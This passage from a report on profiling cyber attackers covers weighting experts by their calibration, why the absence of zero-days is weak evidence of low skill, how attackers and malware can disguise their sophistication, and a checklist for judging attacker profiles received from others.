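A company that knows how accurate its experts have been can give more weight to the better ones. In Cooke's method, experts first answer questions whose answers the organiser already knows. For each question, they give a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the answer. An expert whose ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time is well calibrated. The method gives the most weight to well-calibrated experts whose ranges are also narrow, because anyone can include the right answer by giving a very wide range, such as 0 to 100%.

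Suppose one expert earns a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2. The first puts the chance of a successful theft at 10% and the second at 40%. The weighted estimate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%, compared with a simple average of 25%. If stronger defences are worth buying only when the chance is above 20%, a defender would buy them using the simple average but not the weighted estimate.

Nobody appears to have shown that Cooke's method improves profiles of attackers. Suitable questions are hard to find, because an expert who accurately estimates how many companies patched a flaw within a month may have no idea what a foreign intelligence service can do. With only ten questions, an expert can also earn a high weight by luck.

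The CVSS results support the general idea of testing experts instead of trusting their reputations. In Wunder and colleagues' study, the best predictor of correct ratings was how well people answered seven questions about difficult cases in the documentation. Their self-rated knowledge of the documentation made no difference. But all the factors in the analysis together explained only about 12% of the variation, so weights based on such a test should be modest. A company could start by weighting its experts' forecasts equally and recording them, then introduce different weights if some experts do consistently better over several dozen questions.

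### Attackers who mislead the analyst

An attacker may want to look weaker than it is, so that the victim changes a few passwords and stops investigating. An extortionist may want to look stronger, because a frightened victim is more likely to pay. A state may imitate a criminal gang to avoid retaliation.

The easiest way for a capable attacker to distort its score is to look weaker, since it only has to avoid using its best tools. Many do this anyway. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2025) covers ten years of campaigns by advanced, mostly long-running hacking groups. Only 13.5% of the campaigns used zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Malicious documents were the most common way in.

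Not finding a zero-day is therefore very weak evidence that an attacker is unskilled. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that an intruder belongs to one of these advanced groups and an 80% chance that it is an ordinary criminal who never uses zero-days. Advanced groups use no zero-day 86.5% of the time, so an analyst who finds none should lower the 20% only to about 18% (0.173 ÷ 0.973).

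Malware can look more or less sophisticated than it is. Porcella, Wadhams and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Codifying Malware Sophistication*, define sophistication as the specialised knowledge and effort that went into a program. Nobody can measure this directly from the finished program, so they propose using signs of quality, such as whether the malware recovers from faults and runs on several operating systems. They warn of a "deceptive simplicity paradox", in which an advanced program looks simple because its makers designed it to defeat the usual analysis tools. Malware authors can also add useless code, which makes a program look larger and more complex. They usually do this to avoid detection, but it also misleads analysts who score complexity.

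Some signs of sophistication conflict with each other. Reused, well-organised code suggests a team that maintains its tools over time, but it also helps investigators link attacks to the same group. A careful team may therefore avoid reusing code and look less organised. Porcella and colleagues also mention WikiLoader, a modular program that its makers are believed to sell to several attackers, so its quality is weak evidence of any one buyer's skill.

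Analysts should ask what it would have cost the attacker to fake each piece of evidence.

| Evidence | Cost of faking it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign words in the code, working hours, a boastful ransom note | Almost nothing | Very little by itself |
| A tool that another group is known for | Low if the tool has leaked or is for sale | Access to the tool |
| Simple methods and obvious mistakes | Low for a capable attacker | A minimum level of capability |
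| A working attack on a flaw that nobody knew about | High, because the attacker has to find, buy or generate one | High capability, though perhaps not the attacker's own skill |
| Months of undetected access to a well-guarded network | Very high | High capability |

The analyst can then score the attacker again without the evidence in the first two rows. If the tier changes, the profile depends on evidence that the attacker could have planted. Simple methods set only a minimum score, since some attackers, like the extremist group in Bodeau and colleagues' example, hold back their best methods.

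A company can also test its analysts by having skilled testers act like amateurs during an exercise. If the analysts confidently put the testers in the lowest tier, their ranges are too narrow. The best answer the evidence allows is "at least OC1, with no evidence about the upper limit".

### A checklist for someone else's profile

A company that buys a profile or receives one from another organisation can ask its authors these questions:

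- Which attacker, which kind of attack and which date does the profile cover?
- What is the score for each attribute, before anyone combined them?
- What did the attacker do to earn each high score, and how much of the work did a supplier or an AI model do?
- Are low scores due to evidence of weakness, or to a lack of evidence?
- How well did separate raters agree before they discussed the scores, and on how many attackers?
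- Does the ranking stay the same with different numbers for the answers?
- How accurate were the authors' earlier forecasts, compared with simply using the past rate?
- Which evidence could the attacker have faked cheaply, and what is the score without it?
- Would the company do anything differently if the score were one point higher or lower?
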